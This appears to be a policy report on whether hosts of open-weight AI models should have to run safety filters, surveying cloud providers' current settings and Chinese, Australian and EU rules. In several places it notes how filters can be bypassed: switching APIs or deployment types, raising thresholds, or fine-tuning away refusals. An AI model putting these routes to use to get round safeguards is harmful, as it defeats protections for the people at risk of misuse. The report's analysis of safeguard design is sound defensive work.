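# Safety filters as a condition for hosting open-weight AI models

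## Open-weight models, their hosts and the filters at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter such a model. Many customers instead use a host, or inference provider, because it is easier. A host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it over the internet.

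A hosting condition would require hosts to serve open-weight models only with filters that meet a stated standard. A filter here is software outside the model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Hosts might agree among themselves to adopt the condition, a developer might write it into a model's licence, or a legislature might make it law.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

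Developers release less with an "open-weight" model than with an "open source" one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open source traditionally means also releasing the code, data and methods that outsiders would need to rebuild a model from scratch, and that many AI developers keep those back. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model. Open-weight models are also capable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

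A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can change it or switch it off. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already hold. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer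 worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied in that way.

Monitoring fails for the same reason. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's interface, where staff can check who the customer is, look for signs of misuse and cut off an account. A downloaded copy needs no connection to its developer. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a model running on a consumer's machine has no shared monitoring. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a developer who cannot see how the model is used will struggle to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

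### Four services, and who controls the software in each

People use open-weight models through several kinds of service. These services differ in who decides what software surrounds the model, which is the only difference that matters for a filter.

| Service | What the customer gets | Who chooses the model | Who controls the software around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serverless endpoint | Answers from a shared copy of the model, at a price per token (a fragment of a word) | The host, from its own catalogue | The host |
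| Dedicated endpoint | Machines reserved for one customer, with the host operating the service | Often the customer | The host in part; the customer often chooses the settings |
| Rented GPUs | Bare use of the processors that AI models run on | The customer | The customer |
| Model hub | Model files to download | Whoever downloads | Whoever runs the downloaded copy |

The host of a serverless endpoint can add a filter on its own, because the customer only sends and receives text and has no access to the machine running the model. The host of a dedicated endpoint could also screen requests, since they still pass through its service, but the customer may have brought a modified model and may expect to configure everything around it. With rented GPUs, the customer installs the model and the serving software, so the provider has no natural point at which to read requests. A hub can refuse to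 list a model, which makes the model harder to find, but it never receives the requests that people send to their downloaded copies.

A company can fit more than one of these rows. In a map of the industry, Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit coalition that publishes guidance on AI, lists GitHub as sharing model components, Civitai as letting users run models, and Hugging Face as doing both. In *Open Weight AI Models*, the German company Hetzner advertises an interface to open-weight models that it runs itself, on a site that also sells servers with GPUs. A condition therefore has to apply to the service rather than the company, because otherwise the same company would be both covered and exempt.

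Different hosts can also run the same weights with different software. Beijing-based Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Seven providers were already offering K3 that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot did not write the software that the other hosts use around its model. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for instance, offers K3 under its own trial terms, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model.

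### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of a serverless endpoint asks for ransomware to encrypt a company's files. The request arrives at the host's server with a key that identifies the customer's account. Before the large model receives the text, the input filter sends it to a safety classifier, a smaller model used only to judge whether text breaks a content policy. The classifier typically returns a category, such as malicious software, and a score. If the score exceeds the host's threshold, the server returns an error or a stock refusal without running the large model.

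If the score falls below the threshold, the request goes to the model, which writes its answer token by token. The output filter then runs a classifier on the answer. This can catch what the first check missed, because a request may look innocent, or hide its purpose in code or another language, while the answer plainly contains a working program. The host can hold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it, which makes the customer wait. Or it can release text as the model produces it and stop if the classifier flags it, but by then the customer has already received the beginning of the answer.

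Ansari's definition of output filtering covers separate classifier models, systems in which the main model judges its own output, and systems of fixed rules. Each lets some harmful texts through and blocks some harmless ones.

### Filters and trained refusal

The customer in the example might get no program even from a host without a filter, because developers usually train their models to decline such requests. This trained refusal is part of the weights, so it has the advantage of coming with every copy of the model. But anyone who holds a copy can remove it by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on a chosen set of examples. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and they write that fine-tuning with enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Özcan and colleagues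 describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task.

A host's filter is a separate program with its own weights, running on the host's machine, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. If a host serves one of those thousands of modified models behind an output filter, the model may readily write the ransomware, but the filter may still block it. Ansari likewise distinguishes controls inside a model, which fine-tuning removes, from controls in the platform outside it, which can persist.

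If the main model acts as its own classifier, fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour like any other trained behaviour, so a hosting condition would have to require a classifier that the customer cannot retrain. A customer who may upload a modified model could also train it to write answers in a form that the filter does not recognise. Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a fine-tuner with medium or greater resources. Ansari is deliberately severe in giving no credit for the external parts that survive fine-tuning, but the rating suggests that a filter protects a serverless endpoint, where the host picks the model, better than a dedicated one.

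### The case for acting at the host

Developers commonly deploy AI models with input and output filters. Casper and colleagues consider these filters valuable to release along with the weights, but they argue that open-weight models are hard to manage in part because a user with access to the model can trivially disable the filters. They leave filters out of their own research agenda partly for that reason. Anthropic, a closed-model company, similarly said in July 2026 that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or to monitor their use.

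Both statements are about people who hold the weights and run them. A customer of a serverless endpoint does not have the weights, so they cannot simply delete the filter and must deceive it or go elsewhere. The argument for a hosting condition rests on the fact that hosted use restores much of the control that publication removed, because a company again knows which account sent a request, can see what the model answered and can refuse further service.

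Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, says that hosts offering online inference have more direct control over a model's use, and a better view of it, than sites that only distribute files. It recommends that these hosts monitor use and enforce terms of service that prohibit harm. This is a weaker demand than requiring filters as a condition of hosting, because monitoring can work by closing an account after harm is visible, whereas a filter acts before the answer leaves the server. The document also recommends content filters, but it assigns them to developers, those who adapt models and those who build applications, while a hosting condition would make the host responsible for them.

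The growth of the largest models strengthens the case. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. This reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need a different part of the model. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, described K3 as the largest open-weight model up to that point. Outlook Business, relaying a Reuters report of August 2026, cited analysts who expected few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the computing cost, and called the big cloud companies the main route to business customers. If that is right, most people who use a model of this size do so through a host, even though anyone can download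 it.

Moonshot can also set conditions for those hosts by contract. K3's licence, as quoted by Willison, requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. The blog Interconnected judged that this covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reported negotiations over such agreements. The talks concern money, but an agreement that already has to settle revenue shares and access to data could also include a clause on filters. Governments have also seen that they can act through hosts. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, mentions reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to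 make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

The argument is weakest for small models. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device, and a blocked user can run those without a host. Anyone who can pay for rented GPUs can run even a very large model. The effect of requiring filters therefore depends on displacement, the share of blocked misusers who succeed by moving to an unfiltered host or to their own hardware. In its 2024 document, Partnership on AI said it was unclear how much users prefer cloud versions to local ones. Ansari reviews earlier work on cloud companies as points of control and finds such measures necessary but insufficient.

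In principle, filters also reduce the privacy of using open-weight models. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed the ability to use a model without sharing data with third parties as a benefit of open weights. Customers of a host have already given up some of that confidentiality, and a filter adds a program that inspects everything they write and may record what it flags.

### What an agreement would have to settle

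An agreement that says only "hosts must filter" leaves most of its terms unspecified. The parties would need to settle at least seven questions before they could sign or enforce it.

- Which hosts? The condition could cover serverless endpoints alone or extend to dedicated ones, and it could spare firms below some revenue. Decentralised networks such as Petals and Bittensor, which Ansari discusses, split a single request across machines belonging to different people, so that no one operator is obviously the host.
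- Which models? Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, which makes a rule for all of them hard to justify. Size is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. The rule must also say whether a fine-tuned variant counts as the model it came from.
- Which harms? A short list might contain help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and sexual images of children. The adjustable categories that Ansari records at Google's cloud service are broader: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Every added category brings in more borderline requests.
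- What accuracy? The standard needs a minimum recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, together with a maximum false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. A host can meet either figure alone by blocking everything or nothing. Both figures also depend on the test texts, so the agreement has to name those.
- May customers switch the filter off? Existing products differ widely here. By Ansari's account Amazon sells its filter as a configurable extra, and OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers call if they wish. Google lets customers adjust most thresholds but keeps its filter for child sexual abuse material fixed. A duty to make filters available would change little at such companies, while a duty to keep them on would change a good deal.
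- Who is exempt? Security researchers need working attack code and virologists need to discuss pathogens. Some business customers run filters of their own and may not want to pay for a second set. Each exemption needs a test of eligibility, and someone has to administer it.
- Who checks? Ansari rates most of the available controls as ready for use only where the host cooperates, and lists among the possible threats a host that lies about which model it is running. Outside inspection of a host's traffic is commercially sensitive even when only money is at stake. In Moonshot's talks with the American cloud companies, Outlook Business reported, the auditing of token usage was among the points still unresolved.

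## What hosts do now, from their documentation and terms

Several hosts already answer some of these questions in their product manuals and terms of service, but the answers are easy to misread because companies use words like "guardrails" and "content safety" for three different arrangements. If the host runs a blocking filter, a customer who asks for ransomware gets an error message. If the host only sells a guard model, a safety classifier that customers may connect to their own requests, this customer will not connect it and will get whatever the model writes. If the host relies on a usage policy, the customer also gets the model's answer, and the host may close the account later if it finds out.

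A hosting condition asks for the blocking filter. Microsoft comes closest to having one, though only for some of the open-weight models it hosts.

### Microsoft's default filter

Microsoft sells access to models through Foundry, a platform in its Azure cloud. It publishes separate instructions for an older "classic" portal and for the portal replacing it. The safety filter is much easier to remove under the classic portal's instructions.

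Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a filter that is on by default for text models on serverless endpoints. It checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, rates the severity as safe, low, medium or high, and by default blocks prompts and answers rated medium or above. The filter runs while the service processes the prompt, and a blocked prompt returns an error. Microsoft also screens prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text and code. For two of Meta's Llama models that accept images, it filters text but not images.

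Microsoft's violence category includes weapons and terrorism, so it plausibly covers a request for help with a biological weapon, and its sexual category includes child exploitation. But Microsoft defines violence by physical actions, and no category names malicious software, so the ransomware request could pass a filter that is working as designed. An agreement that copied this default would name hate speech but leave out cyberattacks.

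A classic customer can turn the filter off for a single endpoint, either when first deploying the model or later on the settings page. They can also avoid it by calling the model through a different API. A serverless endpoint may accept requests through more than one API (a format in which a customer's program sends text and receives answers), but Microsoft applies the filter only to the Model Inference API. Requests through another API go unfiltered unless the customer separately sets up Azure AI Content Safety, the classifier service behind the filter. Microsoft warns that going without filtering raises the risk of exposing users to harmful content, which is useful to a business with a public chatbot but won't deter someone who wants that content.

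The API gap may be mostly historical, since Microsoft set 26 August 2026 as the retirement date for the old API's software development kit, and its new portal attaches the filter to the model's deployment instead. Customers may also see the classic filter as a separate item on their bill. When the filter blocks something, they pay for both the check and the call to the model.

In the new portal, Microsoft applies a default set of filter settings, which it calls a guardrail, to every model it sells directly except audio models. Customers who want to turn it off must apply through a form and wait for approval. This is close to what a hosting condition would require, because the host decides who may go without a filter.

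Customers without approval can still loosen the filter somewhat. Microsoft does not let them delete the checks for the four harm categories, but they can change a check's threshold. They can also select another guardrail for a single request by adding a line to that request. Raising the threshold from medium to high lets through everything the classifier rates as medium. Microsoft also offers an "annotate" action, which labels harmful text without blocking it, but does not make clear whether unapproved customers may choose it for the harm categories.

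The setting names are also confusing. A threshold of "low" blocks text of low severity and everything worse, so it is the strictest setting, but Microsoft's overview labels "low" the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive. A customer who followed those labels to tighten the filter would loosen it instead. An agreement would do better to specify which texts a host must block than to name a setting.

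An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database. In Foundry, if an agent has its own guardrail, it completely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks the user's request and the final answer for violence, but not what the model sends to its tools or receives from them. If a tool can run code or send messages, a harmful action may occur before the output filter has a final answer to check.

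### The same platform without the filter

These rules cover what Microsoft calls standard deployments. Many of the more than 10,000 open-source and partner models in Foundry's catalogue run instead on "managed compute", a dedicated endpoint on GPUs that Microsoft operates. These include models from Hugging Face and some from Meta and Mistral. Microsoft lists content filtering as unavailable on managed compute during the public preview, but customers can send their text to Azure AI Content Safety, a separate guard model, themselves.

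Customers frustrated by the default filter can avoid it and stay with Microsoft by moving to Foundry Managed Compute. They have to register for the preview. According to Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026), they can then switch by changing the model's name in their requests, which use the same web address and credentials as requests to other Foundry models. An H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, costs $7.91 an hour, and one is enough to run the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

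Foundry also offers open-weight models that run on the servers of Fireworks AI, a specialist host. They include DeepSeek v3.2, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft applies its default guardrail to these models unless the customer specifies a different one. It states that it does not evaluate the models' safety and that customers are solely responsible for doing so.

Customers can also upload their own versions of several of these models, including Kimi and gpt-oss-120b. If a customer's version has lost its trained refusals, the filter is the main safeguard left.

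Fireworks AI advertises more than 20 open models in Microsoft's Foundry, but it also sells directly to customers, who have separate accounts and deployments. Microsoft's guardrail is part of Foundry, so someone who buys the same model directly from Fireworks gets whatever safeguards Fireworks chooses to run. A condition that bound only Microsoft would not cover these direct customers, even though Fireworks may use the same servers for both groups.

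### Amazon and Google leave the choice to the customer

Amazon's equivalent of Foundry is Bedrock, part of its cloud business, AWS. Amazon also calls its filter a guardrail, but AWS tells Bedrock customers to include one themselves by adding extra parameters to their request. A request without those parameters goes to the model without a guardrail.

Whether a guardrail works also depends on the address to which the customer sends the request. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, guardrails work on the bedrock-runtime address but not on bedrock-mantle. Most models in the catalogue support them. The exceptions are mainly models for search, speech and video, and the only exceptions that write text are OpenAI's closed models GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. Support can also change between versions of a model. For example, guardrails work with version 1.2 of Pegasus,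 a video model from TwelveLabs, but not with version 1.5. If a customer asks for a guardrail on an unsupported model, the request fails, but the same request without a guardrail succeeds.

Amazon already has a filter that can run as part of a request to an open-weight text model, so a hosting condition would mainly change who decides whether to use it. Amazon also lets customers submit any text to a guardrail without calling a model on Bedrock, so an application that gets its answers from another host could still have Amazon screen them. A small host might in principle buy screening this way instead of building its own filter.

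Google once ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta publishes for use alongside its Llama models, by default on hosted Llama models, but later dropped it. An older Chinese-language edition of Google Cloud's instructions, *要求 Llama 預測* ("Request Llama predictions"), includes a Llama Guard switch in each request, on by default. That edition describes Llama Guard as flagging unsafe answers, so the default may not have blocked anything. Google Cloud states that the Llama 4 endpoint does not use Llama Guard, "unlike previous versions". The current English edition, *Request Llama predictions*, also omits the switch from the request format.

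Customers who want Llama Guard must now deploy a copy and send their prompts and answers to it, according to Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models*. Llama Guard accepts 128,000 tokens at once and a single image at the start of the prompt. Maverick, the larger Llama 4 model on Google's service, accepts 524,288 tokens and three images, so Llama Guard can process only about a quarter of Maverick's longest permitted prompt in one pass. For Scout, the other Llama 4 model, the share is about a tenth. These lower limits may be why Google dropped Llama Guard as a default, though Google does not give a reason. A host can split long texts into pieces, but a classifier that checks one piece at a time may miss a request whose meaning depends on the whole.

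Google also sells a screening service, Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a built-in connection to Google's closed Gemini models that works with only one method of calling them. According to Google Cloud's *Call MaaS APIs for open models*, many of the open models Google hosts use a different method, the Chat Completions API. The built-in connection therefore does not appear to work with those models.

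When a customer turns on Model Armor for a whole project, it starts in a mode that inspects text without blocking any, and the customer has to give a second command to make it block. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's platform skips the check and processes the request. A business that wants its application to keep working may prefer this. A hosting condition would need to specify whether a host may serve unscreened answers while its filter is down, because otherwise a host could technically comply with a filter that often fails.

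### Specialist hosts and their terms

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, lets customers fine-tune models and run them on its service. It may also let them download certain open weights, including versions they have modified. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to follow an acceptable use policy. The company reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' activity through automated or manual review. It can suspend an account immediately if the customer breaks the policy or if their use poses a security risk to anyone.

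This is a usage policy as defined above. It gives the company grounds to act against the customer with the ransomware, but does not commit it to checking the request or the answer. Suspension also does little against someone who has already downloaded the weights.

The same terms make customers responsible for complying with the licences of other developers' models, and Thinking Machines Lab says it is not a party to those licences. A developer who wants to use a licence to require hosts to run a safety filter would therefore have to write one that binds the host directly. Otherwise, a host with terms like these could treat the filter as the customer's responsibility.

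Hetzner began selling its interface to open-weight models on 1 December 2026, after a free trial that started in August. Its launch post has sections on data retention, European data protection, prompt caching, cost control and setup, but none on safety filtering. This suggests that Hetzner does not expect filtering to attract customers, though it may still run a filter.

Hetzner promises zero data retention: it neither stores customers' data nor trains models on it. A blocking filter is compatible with that promise, because software can check a text and then discard it. A usage policy is harder to enforce, because a host that receives a complaint about an account has no past prompts or answers to review and would have to start monitoring the account's future requests.

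### The arrangements compared

A dash in the table means that the service's documentation does not settle that point. The large clouds set out forbidden uses mainly in separate contracts.

| Host and service | Filter by default | Can the customer switch it off? | Where it applies | Separate charge | Terms on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models it sells directly (new portal) | On | Only with approval, but thresholds are adjustable | Standard deployments, except audio models | – | – |
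| Microsoft, classic portal | On | Yes, for each endpoint | Serverless endpoints called through one API | Possible | – |
| Microsoft, managed compute (preview) | Absent | Nothing to switch off | Dedicated endpoints have no built-in filter | Customer may buy Content Safety | – |
| Microsoft, models served by Fireworks | On | Customer may choose another guardrail | Per-token and reserved capacity | – | Customer alone must assess safety |
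| AWS, Bedrock | Optional | Yes, by leaving it out | One of two request addresses | – | – |
| Google Cloud, Llama 4 | Absent | Nothing to switch off | Serverless endpoint has no Llama Guard | Customer deploys Llama Guard | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | – | – | – | – | Acceptable use policy; immediate suspension possible |
| Hetzner | None advertised | – | – | – | No storage of customer data |

The number of hosts offering Kimi K3 on its first day suggests that these companies are only a small part of the market. The table is therefore better evidence of how widely practice varies than of how common each practice is. It also shows that filtering by default is commercially possible for a very large host, including for Chinese open-weight models.

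### Kimi K3 and the large American clouds

Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services in early-stage talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to an August 2026 Reuters report relayed by VOA Chinese (2026). The talks were politically awkward because the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot in July of building K3 by large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable model, or training on its outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

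If the three clouds sold K3 under the rules they document now, its safeguards would depend on the seller. Microsoft would filter K3 by default if it sold the model directly or through Fireworks, but not if customers ran it on managed compute during the preview. Amazon would apply a guardrail only if the customer asked for one. Google's treatment of Llama 4 suggests that K3 might have no filter there, although Google could treat K3 differently. Someone who wanted to misuse K3 could use whichever route had the fewest safeguards.

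Putting the same filter clause in all three contracts would close the gaps between these sellers. But Moonshot would have to want it, and a developer paid a share of revenue has some reason not to make its model harder to use.

### Defaults on paper and filters in use

None of these documents gives the share of customers who turn a filter off, raise its threshold or never add one. Defaults probably matter a lot for ordinary customers, because most people leave settings alone, but someone who wants a model to write ransomware has a strong reason to change them. Microsoft's approval process could stop that person, depending on how many applications Microsoft grants and how closely it examines them. Its instructions don't include either detail.

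Documented settings can also fail in practice. On Microsoft's Q&A support forum, a customer using the classic portal reported that a custom filter worked in the test window but not when an agent called the same model. The reply suggested that the customer's setup was probably fine and that the agent route might not be enforcing the filter. The customer noticed the problem only because they tested the filter themselves. One forum thread is not enough to tell how common such failures are.

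Ansari's readiness ratings, which are based on documents from four vendors, have a similar limit. A top rating means that a major provider uses the technology behind a control commercially. Ansari assesses separately whether the control withstands an adversary.

Written terms are even weaker evidence of what hosts do. Thinking Machines Lab's terms give it the right to monitor, but the company could be reading every flagged request or none. Finding out would require the hosts' records of blocked requests and closed accounts, or test requests sent to the live services.

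## Laws, licences and pledges that already ask hosts to filter

Microsoft chose to filter by default and could stop. In China, Australia and the European Union, the law requires some companies that offer generative AI to screen it. Lawmakers did not write these rules mainly for hosts of open-weight models, so it is worth checking whether each rule covers a company that only runs a model someone else built.

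### China's national standard

China regulates generative AI services regardless of how the developer distributed the model. Its Interim Measures, issued in July 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In March 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a document setting out what that assessment should check, according to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

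The "GB/T" label means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But the standard's introductory text links it to the filing and registration of services, so a company that has to register has good reason to follow it.

The standard covers providers that offer a service through an API as well as those with a chat window. A Chinese host selling Kimi K3 to the public by the token would therefore have duties of its own, even though Moonshot trained the model. An American host with no customers in China would have no such duties, so it could run the same weights without the screening required of the Chinese host.

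The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including inciting people to subvert state power and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include trade secrets, privacy, defamation and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list does not name cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the ransomware request would have to come under a general entry, such as content that other laws prohibit.

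Providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" requests. They must also publish a rule for suspending users who keep making such requests, but they choose how many attempts lead to suspension. The standard does not specify what share of these requests the filter must catch.

It is far more exact about answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
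|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each sample |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Testers have to update the question banks at least once a month. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a provider cannot pass by refusing everything political. A hosting condition needs limits on both missed harm and wrongful blocking, and the two refusal tests provide them.

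The pass marks have weaknesses too. The standard allows one answer in ten to fail, and it counts a failure on terrorism the same as a failure on trade secrets. It requires the provider to monitor for adversarial attacks but sets no pass mark for resisting jailbreaks.

More importantly for hosts, these figures measure the model without any output filter. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter cannot raise a host's score on the 90% test. A host with a well-behaved model could pass without a filter. If someone has removed the model's trained refusals, the host would probably fail, however good its filter. The standard's explicit requirement for software that reviews answers during use is in its rules for models on phones and other devices, which must carry a keyword library and keep safety logs.

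A company that only runs someone else's model would also struggle to meet the standard's rules on training data. Assessors must check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. The standard has no separate rules for a host that never had the developer's data.

Under the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and suspend a service that does not comply. Providers do not have to publish their test scores, so outsiders cannot easily judge compliance. CSET says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. The drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, so the industry at least had a chance to object to thresholds it could not meet.

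### Australia's categories

Australia's duties depend on the type of service. The *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), a binding instrument from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, took effect on 22 December 2024. It applies to services based anywhere in the world, so far as people in Australia use them.

The strictest category for AI is the "high impact generative AI" service, which lets people generate material and could produce content in the most restricted classes under Australian law, such as X18+ films. eSafety (2024) gives pornography generators and some "nudify" apps as examples. The provider must prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism, and must test its models regularly. It must also automatically detect child sexual abuse material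 in prompts and outputs, which amounts to a legal duty to filter both.

The duty can cover a company that runs someone else's model. Under a note in the standard, providers that lack full visibility or control of their models are expected to rely on any other systems available to them. A host that cannot retrain a model can still put a classifier in front of it.

A provider can leave the category by adding controls that make the risk of generating such content "immaterial". The regulator added this option after consultation, according to eSafety's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024). The option gives hosts a reason to filter before anyone orders them to, because an effective filter also removes reporting and complaint-handling duties. But the standard specifies no recall, false positive rate or test set for "immaterial", so the host in effect decides for itself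 whether its filter is good enough until the regulator disagrees.

Two other categories take many hosts out of these rules. The first is what the standard calls enterprise services, which are sold to organisations. One of its examples is a service that supplies pre-trained AI models for a business to build into its product. Providers of these services must hand over certain documents on request and notify the regulator of changes that significantly raise the risk, but they do not have to filter. That duty falls on the business whose app reaches the public. A serverless host whose customers are companies fits the enterprise category well, although a serverless endpoint is where a host can most easily add a filter.

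A host that sells the same endpoint to individuals fits the definition less well, since the account holder must be an organisation. If a service falls under several categories, its main purpose usually determines which one applies.

The standard also requires a hub that lets people upload models to have systems that deter and disrupt attempts to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The hub's terms must oblige uploaders to take appropriate steps against that use, and the hub must act when it learns of such use, for example by limiting access to a model. The standard does not treat the hub as a high impact generative AI service, even if it also runs models for its visitors. A company like Hugging Face, which both stores and runs models, therefore avoids the specific duty to check prompts and outputs that a smaller company that only runs models might have.

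The regulator can seek civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and it has had some effect on a foreign hub. In November 2025 it announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were misusing models on the site. The new terms, which apply worldwide, require account holders to take steps to keep the models they upload from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, but they do not add a filter.

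An outside test suggests that uploaders have added few filters. A European watchdog reports that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The test does not prove a breach of the Australian clause on children, because it concerned adult women. It does show that tools capable of producing abusive images had little filtering in mid-2026.

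### The European ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. The new wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person. It poses little risk to a host that serves only text models.

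According to the regulation's preamble, a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. An ordinary image generator with no safeguards could easily be in breach under the second test, even if its makers advertise it for harmless uses.

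The preamble lists filters among the measures a provider can choose, alongside cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and detecting abuse. Whichever it chooses, the result must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The measures must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". A filter that fails when a user rewords the request would probably fall short. It is less clear whether a provider must also guard against fine-tuning, since retraining a model looks like a significant modification.

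Unlike China's numerical standard, this one is flexible. It should become stricter as classifiers improve, without anyone amending the law, but a host cannot know in advance whether it has done enough.

How the ban applies to a host that only runs someone else's model depends on whether the host counts as a provider or a deployer. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system. The amended law prohibits a deployer only from using AI to make the banned material, so a deployer has no general duty to install a filter.

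A host with its own branded web page for generating images looks much like a provider. The preamble mentions providers that keep control through a platform or web interface, and suggests that they could also follow up and report misuse. A host that sells only API access has a better argument for exemption, because it supplies a model and the customer turns it into a system. If regulators accept this argument, the duty to filter moves to the customer, much as it does for enterprise services in Australia. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, would be a sensible place to settle the question.

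The preamble also says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. This leniency towards developers strengthens the case for intervening at the host.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* lists a maximum penalty of €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain or go to court. The ban is too new to have a record of compliance. On the day it began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, all of which help people find nudification apps. The Commission did not announce any requests to hosts that run the models behind those apps.

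For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women. For 22 members, a page with their name and their biography or portrait linked directly to an AI generation tool. *Targeted and Ignored* argues that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. It calls for the ban to cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. A filter duty that binds only well-known hosts would likewise miss smaller ones.

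### Pledges and licences

American law provides less basis for requiring hosts to filter. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not to companies that only run them. For now, any shared duty to filter among American hosts would have to come from a pledge or a contract.

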